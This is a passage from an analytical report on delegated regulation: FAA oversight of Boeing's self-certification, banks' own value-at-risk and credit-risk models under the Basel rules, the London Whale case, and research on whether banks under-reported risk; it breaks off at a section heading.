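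The FAA also had good reason to examine the instruction, which came up in 16 compliance cases between 2018 and 2023, nine that Boeing disclosed and seven that the FAA raised. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at the 737 factory and alleged 68 violations, but did not specifically cite the instruction in any of them. The agency's systems were poor at connecting repeated findings, and it normally destroyed the records five years after closing a case. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning had contributed to the accident.

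The FAA also had few staff overseeing Boeing's production. It had 23 inspectors and 11 engineers managing the company's production certificate, and only five of the inspectors covered the 737 programme, while the factory was building 30 to 38 aircraft a month. None of the inspectors the NTSB interviewed had been trained to oversee a safety management system. After the accident, the FAA began hiring more than 15 additional inspectors and placing more inspectors in the factories. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that many of the NTSB's recommendations echoed a 2024 report by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, and that the FAA was already working to implement them. The agency said it had "fundamentally changed" its oversight of Boeing since the accident.

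### How Boeing regained the authority

The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June 2025. On 29 September, it began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks, and issued them itself in the other weeks. The FAA (2025) said it made the change after reviewing Boeing's production quality, and that it would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from the following Monday. Over eight months, it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates.

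The FAA also raised the cap on 737 MAX production that it had imposed after the door-plug accident. The cap was 38 a month in September 2025, when Boeing hoped to reach 42 by the end of the year, the Lynnwood Times reported. By the summer of 2026 it had risen to 47, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. Boeing had built about 52 a month before the crashes. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes better factory quality and the regulator's trust as crucial to Boeing's plans to raise production. Boeing therefore had a large commercial interest in the outcome of the trial.

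There is a reasonable case that Boeing earned the authority back. It waited seven years for the MAX and four for the 787, and the FAA returned the work in stages. Alternating weeks allowed a sensible comparison, because both sides did the same job on the same production lines in the same months. If Boeing's representatives had been approving aircraft without proper checks, the FAA should have found noticeably more defects in its own weeks. The door plug case also supports the agency's plan for its inspectors, because someone who watches workers reinstall a part can catch a mistake that is hard to see once the aircraft is complete.

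The weakness is that outsiders cannot check the decision. In its announcements, the FAA did not define "comparable", say how many aircraft each side had certified, or list the defects each had found. It also set no threshold for returning the authority or withdrawing it again, and the 2020 Act did not require one. If the FAA restricts an ODA after the expert panel's review, the Act lets its administrator set whatever conditions he or she thinks necessary for restoring the ODA's authority.

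Similar findings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because both inspectors can miss the same problem. The FAA's own final check had passed the Alaska Airlines aircraft. Boeing also knew which weeks it was responsible for and that the FAA was comparing results, so its representatives had good reason to be strict during the trial.

Eight months is a short time to detect rare defects. If Boeing built as many MAXs as the cap allowed, it produced about 300 to 375 in that period and certified at most about half of them itself, or roughly 170. If one aircraft in 1,000 passed the final check with a dangerous fault, the chance that none of those 170 had one would be 0.999 to the power of 170, or about 84%, so a clean record would be likely even at that unacceptable rate. The missing bolts seem to have been a rare error. After the accident, operators inspected almost all of the 171 aircraft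 covered by the FAA's emergency order and found the bolts in place on every one they inspected.

The trial was better suited to measuring common faults, and the FAA probably used it for that. It gives fair support to the claim that Boeing's final check is now about as good as the government's, but it cannot show that either check would catch another fault like the one with the door plug. Whether such a fault is caught depends more on how the FAA uses the inspectors' time it has saved. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, reports that the agency will continue its inspections and audits and will monitor critical assembly work. Regular figures on the hours inspectors spend on the factory floor, and what they find there, would let others judge whether the exchange was worthwhile.

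None of this shows how well the FAA now supervises design approval, where the MAX's original fault lay. The 737-10, another version of the MAX, is a more relevant test. The FAA certified it in 2026, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA certifies B737-10*. The 2020 Act had been in force for more than five years by then, so its rules on disclosure and human-factors assumptions applied to the final years of the certification work. But the FAA approved the original MAX too, so the 737-10's approval alone is weak evidence that those rules improved the checking.

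## Banks' own models of trading losses

Bank regulators delegated more than the FAA did, which still writes the standard a design must meet. Since the late 1990s, regulators have relied partly on a large bank's own model to set how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses, so a bank that reports less risk can hold less capital.

### Bank capital and risk-weighted assets

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. A bank with loans and securities worth 100 that owes its depositors and other lenders 94 has capital of 6. It can lose up to 6 and still repay them in full. Capital is a source of the bank's funding, not cash held in a vault, and it comes mainly from shareholders, whom the bank has no duty to repay.

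Regulators set a minimum level of capital because a bank's owners do not bear the whole cost of its failure. According to Weber, taxpayers may have to pay for a rescue, and losses can spread through the financial system. Shareholders keep the profit from a risky bet that succeeds, so they tend to prefer less capital than the public would choose.

The first Basel Accord, in 1988, set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, the sum of its assets after each is multiplied by a weight for its risk. An ordinary company loan counted in full, a home mortgage usually at half its value, and a loan to the government of a rich country not at all. A bank with 100 of each therefore had risk-weighted assets of 150 and needed capital of 12.

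Those weights covered the risk that borrowers fail to repay, but not market risk, which is the risk that a bank loses money when the prices of the bonds, shares and currencies it trades change. In April 1993 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors from the main financial centres, proposed a set of fixed capital charges for market risk.

### The banks' reply

Several large banks already measured market risk with their own models. *Basel III C* (McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick, 2014) traces the practice to Bankers Trust, which began in the late 1970s to compare the return on a transaction with the capital needed to cover its largest likely loss. J.P. Morgan published its RiskMetrics model in 1994, and many other banks built on it. The industry asked the committee to accept such models in place of the fixed charges. The committee proposed this in April 1995 and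 adopted it in January 1996 in the Market Risk Amendment to the Accord.

The banks had a good argument about hedging. Suppose a bank holds two positions, each of which could lose 10 on a bad day. A fixed rule that adds them gives a risk of 20. If the positions are unrelated, they will seldom both lose heavily on the same day, and the standard portfolio formula gives the square root of 10² + 10², or about 14. If the bank bought one position to offset the other, and their correlation is −0.9, the formula gives only about 4.5. A rule that requires capital for a risk of 20 in every case greatly overstates the risk of the hedged portfolio and gives the bank no reason to hedge.

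Under the same formula, if the correlation rises from −0.9 to zero in a crisis, the potential loss roughly triples, even though the bank has made no trades.

Regulators also worried that a bank subject to fixed rules might treat compliance as enough and neglect its own risk management, as McNamara and colleagues explain. A lower capital charge would reward banks for building better systems. The Basle Committee (December 1996) reported that, in tests on the actual portfolios of several major banks, the banks' own models generally produced a lower charge than the standardised approach. It defended the difference as proper recognition of diversification.

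The committee had proposed multiplying each model's result by three. Some banks replied that their models were precise enough to need no multiple, but the committee kept it. The Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) gives the reasons. Large price movements happen more often than the usual statistical assumptions imply, and volatilities and correlations can change abruptly. Models also ignore trading within the day, value complex instruments in simplified ways and cannot adequately capture exceptional market events.

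The committee had also planned to make banks add up their figures for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities, but it gave way in the final rule and let them count correlations between these categories if the supervisor was satisfied with how they measured them. It was stricter about "specific risk", the risk that one company's bond or share moves differently from the market. The banks offered little evidence that their models captured this for bonds, so the committee set a floor at half the standardised charge. BIS's *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment* later applied a multiple of four to models of specific risk that left out sudden events and defaults.

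This exchange counts against the strongest version of the expertise argument. Supervisors who had not built the models could still list the main ways the models might fail and notice when banks had no evidence for a claim.

### Value-at-risk, the 1996 rule and the backtest

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days, which the 1996 rule sets at 1%. Under that rule, a bank with a one-day VaR of $50 million should lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in 100. VaR does not measure how much more the bank could lose on those days.

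Many banks calculate value at risk (VaR) by historical simulation. The bank works out what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days, and takes the fifth-worst result as its VaR. The bank doesn't have to assume any particular shape for the distribution, but it does have to assume that the near future will resemble the sample period.

For capital purposes, the rule uses the loss over ten trading days instead of one, because a bank may be unable to sell its positions quickly. Banks may get the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day VaR by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The required capital is then the higher of two numbers:

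- the previous day's VaR
- the average VaR over the previous 60 business days, multiplied by at least three.

The second number is nearly always higher, because the first exceeds it only when VaR jumps to more than three times its recent average. To combine the result with the requirement for loans, the bank multiplies it by 12.5, the inverse of 8%, and adds the product to its risk-weighted assets. US regulators set out the same formula in the Federal Register (1996).

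A bank needs its supervisor's explicit approval to use a model. The bank must base the model on at least a year of market data, run stress tests and meet standards for internal oversight. Supervisors may also ask the bank to run the model on a test portfolio.

The main continuing check is the backtest, in which the bank counts the days in the past year, called exceptions, when its trading loss exceeded its VaR. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 trading days. The multiple stays at three if there are four exceptions or fewer. It rises in steps from the fifth exception and reaches its maximum of four at the tenth.

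The backtest lets a supervisor check a bank's model without matching the bank's expertise, because counting exceptions requires only the bank's daily VaR and daily profits. But the count is noisy. A bank with a perfectly accurate model still has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a year. If returns are normally distributed, a bank that understates its VaR by 10% has a slightly better than even chance of having four or fewer exceptions and so avoiding any penalty.

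### What a bank gains by understating its risk

Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is 10, and that it must hold capital of 30 if it reports this honestly. The table shows the results of reporting a lower VaR, again assuming normal returns. The bank holds the lower amount of capital in the third column until exceptions build up and the multiple rises.

| Reported VaR | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Capital at a multiple of 3 | Multiple after the backtest | Capital after the backtest |
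|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| 8 | 8 | 24 | 3.75 | 30 |
| 7.5 | 10 | 22.5 | 4 | 30 |
| 5 | 31 | 15 | 4 | 20 |
| 2.5 | 70 | 7.5 | 4 | 10 |

The penalty is well designed for moderate understatement. A bank that reports 8 can expect about eight exceptions, and the higher multiple brings its capital back to 30, so the bank gains only from the delay before the multiple rises.

The multiple stops rising after ten exceptions, so a bank that reports less than 7.5 needs less capital than it should hold, even after the full penalty. A bank that reports 5 needs at most 20, a third less than it should. It would also have about 31 exceptions a year, roughly 12 times the expected number, which no competent supervisor could attribute to bad luck. The supervisor could then require the bank to repair the model or withdraw approval for it.

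The formula alone does not make a large misstatement unprofitable, so the rule relies on the supervisor's willingness to act against one. Acting is hard because exceptions multiply when markets are in turmoil, and withdrawing approval then forces the bank to raise capital when investors are least willing to supply it. The bank can also argue, often with some justification, that the market had changed and its model had not yet adjusted.

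### How accurate the models were

*How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002) was the first direct test of models that banks used. It drew on daily value-at-risk (VaR) figures and trading results from six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. The paper compared the banks' forecasts with those of a GARCH model, a standard statistical method that predicts tomorrow's volatility from recent volatility. The GARCH model used only each bank's total daily profit or loss, not its holdings.

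The banks' models forecast no better than the simple model, even though they used far more information. A large bank had tens of thousands of positions, exposed to several thousand interest rates, exchange rates and other prices.

In normal times the banks overstated their risk. Across about 3,640 bank-days, an accurate 1% VaR would have produced about 36 exceptions, and the banks had 16. But 14 of the 16 fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. At one bank, losses on exception days exceeded VaR by an average of almost six times the standard deviation of its daily results.

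The simple model produced 43 exceptions, somewhat closer to the right number, and its average VaR was lower at five of the six banks. It also responded faster to the three months of turmoil. At four of the five banks that had exceptions, its VaR was 80% to 250% higher in that period than in the previous three months, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%.

Berkowitz and O'Brien offer several explanations, none involving bad faith. No model could measure the joint behaviour of thousands of prices every day, so the banks used rough approximations. Some added up the VaRs of separate desks as if all of them would have their worst day together. The rules required at least a year of data, which made the models slow to adjust. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, adds that supervisors punished banks for too many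 exceptions but not for too few, which encouraged caution.

An outsider with one column of figures could forecast a bank's trading losses as well as the bank's own specialists, which counts against the expertise argument but does not refute it. The outsider could not have said which positions were dangerous or what to sell. Those facts are more useful than the forecast for managing a trading business, but a supervisor who only wants to know whether the bank has enough capital needs them less.

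The crisis that began in 2007 was a much harder test, and the models did worse. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Before June 2007, the banks' losses almost never exceeded VaR. After that date, they exceeded it on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two.

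A rate of 10% means about 25 exceptions a year. If returns were normally distributed, a bank would have that many if it reported a VaR of 5.5 when the true figure was 10, so the worst of the five was near the extreme case in the table. Returns in a crisis are not normally distributed, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the size of the error.

Much of the error arose because the banks' VaRs took months to adjust. Three of the five banks used standard historical simulation, and the five used about three years of market data on average. In a sample of 750 days, the 1% VaR is roughly the eighth-worst result, so several very bad days have to occur before it reflects them. A GARCH model did better here too, although it also had too many exceptions.

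O'Brien and Szerszen also found that the banks' VaRs predicted the size of the next day's gains and losses better than the simple models did, except at the two worst performers during the crisis. Knowing their current positions evidently helped the banks. They were better at distinguishing risky days from quiet ones than at estimating how much they could lose.

Banks' models look more cautious over longer periods than the crisis figures suggest. In *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, Tran, Gilder and Joseph examined seven banks from 2001 to 2014 and found that the banks' models tended to overstate VaR. This is compatible with the other results, because calm years outnumber crisis years in any long sample. But banks hold capital for crises, so an average that includes many calm years is a poor measure of whether they had enough.

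The backtest was also weaker in practice than as written. Most banks compared VaR, which measures losses on the positions they hold, with daily profits that included fees and commissions. This steady income can hide trading losses that would otherwise count as exceptions. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that the practice could lead supervisors to accept faulty models and could significantly reduce required capital. A 2013 rule required banks to leave out such income, a repair that did not take a specialist.

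### Whether banks short of capital reported less risk

A bank's model can understate risk by mistake or because the bank wanted a low number. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) tried to distinguish between these causes. A bank with little capital gains most from a low VaR because it needs a lower capital requirement immediately and can raise money later, perhaps in a better market. If banks respond to this incentive by under-reporting risk, exceptions should become more common after their capital falls.

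They collected VaR figures and exceptions from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, a total of 497 bank-quarters. An accurate model should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The average was close to that, at 0.54, but the rate varied widely over time.

| Period | Average exceptions per bank-quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |
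| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

UBS, the Swiss bank, had 25 exceptions in its worst quarter, or about two trading days in five.

When a bank's ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, about twice the sample average. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own usual record and with other banks in the same quarter, so neither a permanently poor model nor a general market shock can explain the result. Taking more risk would not explain it either, because a riskier portfolio should have a higher VaR, and losses should still exceed that VaR on only one day in 100.

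The relationship was stronger at banks with larger trading businesses, after a fall in a bank's share price and when the financial system was under stress. Reported VaR also followed recent market volatility less closely when a bank was short of capital, which suggests that banks under-reported risk partly through their modelling choices.

Being unprepared for the crisis, for instance, might still have both worsened a bank's model and reduced its capital. To address this possibility, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the backtest's threshold of five exceptions in the past year. A bank with four has good reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring closer scrutiny and a higher multiple, while a bank with five already faces much of that. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it.

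The test is clever but not conclusive. Banks with bad models are more likely to have five or more exceptions, so the test works only if model quality is similar at banks with four exceptions and banks with five. The sample is also small, and most of its exceptions come from three unusual years. The results are good evidence that some banks adjusted their figures in their own favour when they needed to, but they do not show that any particular bank did so on purpose.

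For most banks, the amount of capital at stake was moderate. In 2008 the capital charge based on VaR averaged about $1.7 billion, or 4.1% of a bank's core capital, though it reached 13.3% at one bank. It also averaged about half of the year's dividends. A bank with plenty of capital had little to gain from understating its VaR. The conflict of interest seems to have grown when a bank was in trouble, which is also when the supervisor most needed an accurate figure. The economists' model of delegation, by contrast, treats the firm's conflict of interest as fixed.

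Banks also had ample room to choose how they modelled risk. In 2013 the Basel Committee gave the same imaginary trading portfolios to 17 banks in nine jurisdictions and asked how much capital they would have to hold under their own models. McNamara and colleagues report that the answers ran from €8.6 million to €18.5 million for one highly diversified portfolio, and from €6.3 million to €19.7 million for another. Important causes of the spread included the length of the data period and the way the models combined different kinds of risk. A bank could therefore defend a wide range of figures as honest professional judgement, and a supervisor with only one bank's figure could not tell where in the range it lay. The spread does not prove manipulation, since the banks had nothing to gain from the imaginary portfolios.

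### The London Whale

The best-documented failure of a VaR model happened at JPMorgan Chase, which had published RiskMetrics and had a strong reputation for risk management. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes the failure in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of the portfolios it ran from London held credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank described the portfolio as a hedge against its other credit risks. Its positions grew so large that other traders called Bruno Iksil, who ran them, the London Whale. The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

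In January 2012 the office exceeded its internal VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit while the office hurried to finish a new VaR model. The office's traders had long thought the old model overstated their risk. The new model took effect at the end of the month and halved the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, and the traders kept adding to their positions.

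The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. The bank's internal reviewers knew this and approved the model anyway. After the losses, JPMorgan's own investigators found an error in one formula. To measure how much a price had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. For a move from 100 to 110, the right answer is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%. Because the sum is twice the average, the error halved every movement calculated this way and so lowered the estimate of volatility on which VaR depends.

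In April the bank told investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. The portfolio eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

Other measures inside the bank had also shown signs of trouble. Between January and April the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times. In the spring, a separate calculation by the bank's experts for a newer capital rule projected that the portfolio could lose as much as $6.3 billion in a year, which was very close to the eventual loss. The office's chief market risk officer thought the figures looked like "garbage", and the people in charge of the portfolio did not believe the estimate.

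The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), JPMorgan's main bank supervisor, had staff stationed at the bank. The bank told the OCC that its Chief Investment Office had exceeded its limit and that a new model would lower the office's VaR. In January it also told the agency that it planned to shrink the portfolio, but the portfolio then grew. The bank's regular reports left out figures on the portfolio's size and losses, and some monthly reports stopped arriving. The Senate investigators blamed the bank for withholding information, but they also criticised the OCC for failing to follow up the breaches, notice the missing reports or question the new model.

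The loss never threatened the bank. JPMorgan still earned about $21 billion in 2012, so the case is weak evidence about whether the bank had enough capital overall. It is better evidence about supervision, because a supervisor does not need to be able to build a VaR model to ask why a portfolio's measured risk halved about two weeks after the portfolio exceeded its limit.

The OCC later hired more people who could examine the banks' models. McNamara and colleagues report that its staff of quantitative economists grew from 31 to 53 after the financial crisis, and that in 2014 it announced plans to build its own models to check the banks' results. An anonymous Treasury official called the effort a waste of time, partly because government modellers had less experience than those at the banks. That may be true of the hardest modelling questions, but an examiner who asks for the spreadsheet needs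 less experience to find a formula that divides by a sum instead of an average.

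## Banks' own estimates of credit risk

For most large banks, credit risk (the risk that borrowers fail to repay) matters far more than market risk (the risk of trading losses). The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) used supervisory data from 102 large banks and found that credit risk accounted for 64% of the average bank's required capital, and market risk for less than 10%. Basel II, which the committee published in 2004, let banks use their own estimates for credit risk too.

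The change addressed a weakness in fixed weights, which can push banks towards riskier borrowers. Suppose a bank can lend 100 to either of two companies. The safe one has a 0.1% chance of defaulting within a year and pays 1 more in interest than the loan costs the bank. The risky one has a 2% chance and pays 3 more. If the bank loses 45% of any loan that defaults, it can expect to earn about 0.96 a year on the safe loan and 2.1 on the risky one. Under a fixed weight of 100%, the bank must hold capital of 8 against each loan, so the safe loan returns 12% on capital and the risky loan 26%.

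Basel II kept fixed weights as the standardised approach, with a weight of 100% for companies that had no external credit rating. It also offered an internal ratings-based approach, in which the bank's estimates determine the weight of each loan. Under that approach, the safe loan in the example needs capital of 2.4 and the risky one 9.2. The returns become 40% and 23%, so the bank now prefers the safer borrower.

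### How an estimate becomes a capital requirement

The main estimate is the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. A bank usually works out which figures in companies' accounts predicted past defaults, then applies the result to its current borrowers. It can also include judgements about, for example, the quality of a company's management.

In the "foundation" version of the approach, the bank estimates only the probability of default (PD) and the regulator supplies the other figures. In the "advanced" version, the bank also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and the share of that amount the bank would lose, called the loss given default (LGD).

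A formula fixed by the regulator then gives the capital needed for each unit lent:

capital = LGD × (bad-year default rate − PD) × maturity adjustment

The bad-year default rate is the share of similar borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 is worse. The formula subtracts the PD because banks should cover their average losses from income and provisions, and need capital for the losses beyond that. The bad-year rate is:

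N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

N uses the normal distribution to convert a number of standard deviations into a probability, and G does the reverse. G(0.999), about 3.09, represents a year so bad that it is expected only once in 1,000 years. R is a correlation that measures how strongly borrowers' finances depend on the wider economy. The regulator sets it at 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD), so it falls from 0.24 for the safest companies towards 0.12 for the riskiest.

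The maturity adjustment raises the capital requirement for longer loans, which have more time to deteriorate. For a 2.5-year loan, it equals 1 ÷ (1 − 1.5b), where b is (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)². Multiplying that requirement by 12.5, as for trading losses, gives the risk weight.

For a corporate loan of 100 million with a PD of 1%, the foundation version uses a standard LGD of 45% and a standard maturity of two and a half years. R is 0.193, and the bad-year default rate is 14.0%. Subtracting the PD leaves 13.0%, and 45% of that is about 5.9%. The maturity adjustment of 1.26 raises the result to 7.4%. The bank therefore needs capital of 7.4 million, and the risk weight is 92%.

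If the bank estimates the probability of default (PD) at 0.5%, the default rate in a bad year falls to 9.8%, the risk weight to 70% and the required capital to 5.6 million. Halving the PD therefore cuts the required capital by about a quarter. Both risk weights match the table in the Basel II rules, which is also the source of the figures below.

| PD | Risk weight | Capital for a loan of 100 million |
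|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29.65% | 2.4 million |
| 0.5% | 69.61% | 5.6 million |
| 1% | 92.32% | 7.4 million |
| 2% | 114.86% | 9.2 million |
| 5% | 149.86% | 12.0 million |

Basel II also multiplied the total by 1.06, which the table leaves out.

The risk weight is most sensitive to the PD when the borrower is safe. Reducing a PD from 0.5% to 0.1% lowers the weight by 40 percentage points, while reducing one from 5% to 2% lowers it by 35. In the advanced version, capital is also proportional to LGD, so a bank that estimates an LGD of 30% instead of 45% needs a third less capital.

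### Why a supervisor struggles to test a PD

A bank needs its supervisor's approval for each model. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how this worked in Germany. A bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and had to check it against actual defaults every year. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters between them.

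The annual check is much weaker than the backtest for VaR. A trading model can be tested on about 250 days a year, but a loan portfolio has only one default rate a year. Suppose a bank has 100 borrowers and reports a PD of 1% for each, when the true PD is 2%. Even if defaults are independent, there is a 40% chance that at most one borrower defaults that year, and the model will look accurate. Defaults actually cluster in recessions, so several good years in a row are little evidence that the estimates are high enough.

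Supervisors can get around part of this problem by comparing different banks' estimates of the same company's chance of default. The estimates should match, because loan contracts in most countries, including Germany, put a company in default on all its loans if it defaults on one.

### Different estimates for the same borrowers

For its 2013 exercise, the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions to assess the same set of governments, banks and large companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. They differed most about governments and least about companies.

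The committee then calculated how far a capital ratio of 10% would move if each bank used the median risk weights instead of its own. For 22 of the 32 banks, it would move by less than one percentage point. For the most extreme banks, it would move by up to two points, so a reported ratio of 10% might be only 8% under the median weights. This calculation assumes that a bank's estimates for the test borrowers are typical of its wider lending to governments, banks and companies.

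Much of this disagreement could be honest, because large companies and rich governments seldom default and banks have little data to estimate the risk from. A similar European exercise with 35 banks also found significant differences. McNamara and colleagues report that the causes included different definitions of default, rating scales with more or fewer grades, and limited data.

Banks' average risk weights also differ because banks hold different assets, so a low average is poor evidence of manipulation on its own. Among 67 banks in the committee's data, the average weight for credit risk ranged from 11% to 62% under Basel II. It would have ranged from 22% to 64% under the fixed weights of Basel I. The committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation under Basel II to real differences in what the banks held, and the rest to the practices of banks and their supervisors.

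The committee acknowledged that nobody knew the true level of risk. Its exercise could show that banks disagreed, but not which were wrong or whether those with low estimates had a reason to want low ones.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, looked for such a reason. They used confidential data on large American syndicated loans, which several banks share. Fifteen banks reported quarterly probabilities of default (PDs) for these loans between 2010 and 2013, though only nine did so from the start. The sample covered 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers. Plosser and Santos compared each bank's PD with the median for the same loan in the same quarter.

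Banks' average gaps ranged from 25% below the median to 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs. When a bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower, its PDs were about 0.07 points lower. Across whole portfolios, the difference between banks with low and high capital reached one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by about a third.

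The mechanical link between PDs and capital ratios cannot explain this result, because reporting lower PDs reduces a bank's risk-weighted assets and so raises its capital ratio. The relationship also held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. That comparison removes any permanent difference in attitude, which addresses the more serious objection that bolder banks may both hold less capital and judge their borrowers more optimistically.

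They also examined interest rates at eight of the banks. PDs explained less of the variation in rates at banks with less capital, which suggests, though the sample is small, that these banks knew things about their borrowers that their reported PDs left out. Some of the 15 banks were still in trial runs of Basel II, so their PDs did not yet determine their required capital. Those banks had reason to develop models that would produce low PDs later, but their immediate incentive was weaker than that of a bank already using its PDs to set capital.

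Comparing banks' PDs with the median also cannot show whether the typical PD is right, because if every bank understates the risk by half, none of them stands out.

### Reported PDs and actual defaults in Germany

Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, from 2008 to 2012, to compare banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) with what happened to the borrowers. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 had chosen the internal ratings-based approach, and they accounted for about half of the loans.

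Germany introduced the approach in stages, which created something close to an experiment. Banks moved to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. During the transition, each bank had to report PDs for all its loans, but the PDs affected required capital only in the portfolios that had already moved.

| Loans of the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Average reported PD | Actual default rate | Average interest rate |
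|---|---|---|---|
| PD did not yet affect capital | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| PD affected capital | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |

The bank's estimates of the probability of default were slightly too high where they had no effect on capital, but where they reduced its capital requirement, they were too low in each of the five years.

Part of the shortfall was probably due to the recession. In 2008 the PDs that affected capital averaged 1.5%, but 3.1% of the loans defaulted. By 2010 the figures were much closer, at 2.0% and 2.3%. But the recession affected both groups of loans, and the difference between their errors was steadier, at 1.6 percentage points in 2008 and still 1.0 in 2012.

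The two groups might have contained different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new approach. For the same company in the same year, the estimated probability of default (PD) was 22% to 29% lower at the bank where it affected the capital requirement. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting that gap would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

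Proportional errors were largest among the borrowers that looked safest. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under the new approach into four equal groups by reported probability of default.

| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of the PD | Capital per 100 lent without collateral, using reported PDs | The same, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | Nearly 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
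| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

In the safest group, the average PD was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Defaults were still rare enough that a person reading any one company's file would be unlikely to notice the error. But under the formula, required capital rises fastest with PD for safe borrowers, so small errors there have large effects. Behn and colleagues estimated that if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital against these loans, 76% more than they had to hold. About €24 billion of that came from the safest group.

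This is a rough measure of missing capital because the formula already adds a margin for a bad year to the long-run average probability of default. Putting a recession's default rate into it counts part of the downturn twice. The comparison between the two groups of loans does not have this problem and is the stronger evidence.

### What happened when supervisors approved the models

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010, before and after supervisors approved their models. Approval reduced a bank's average risk weight by 2.9 percentage points. For the average bank, with a weight of 51.5%, this was enough to raise the reported capital ratio from about 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

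A fall of this kind does not show that anything went wrong. Regulators had deliberately set the formula so that the new approach would require slightly less capital on average, to compensate banks for the cost of adopting it. Mariathasan and Merrouche list four other possible explanations:

- The banks moved into safer assets.
- The new models measured risk more accurately than the old weights.
- The models were wrong by mistake.
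- The banks chose assumptions that reduced their capital requirements.

They tested the first by controlling for the types of loan each bank held. Few banks published enough detail for this, which left only 148 annual observations. In one version of the test, the average effect was no longer statistically significant, but it remained significant for banks with little capital.

If banks' own models measured risk more accurately, risk weights should have become better at predicting which banks would fail. Among banks that later failed or needed a rescue, the average risk weight rose beforehand at those still using fixed weights, as expected. It did not rise at those using their own models, and it fell at the ones that also had little capital.

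Mariathasan and Merrouche compared countries to test whether the lower risk weights were mistakes or strategic. Approval to use their own models reduced banks' risk weights less where the rules on external audits were stricter, and more where supervisors had many such banks to watch. This suggests strategy, because innocent mistakes should not depend much on how closely banks are watched. The test is only moderately convincing, though, because closer supervision can also catch innocent mistakes and countries differ in many other ways.

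They also found no sign that banks with little capital had more bad loans after approval. More bad loans would have suggested that these banks' models were simply worse. But they acknowledge that such a bank might also be slower to admit that a loan had gone bad.

### Honest error or strategic reporting?

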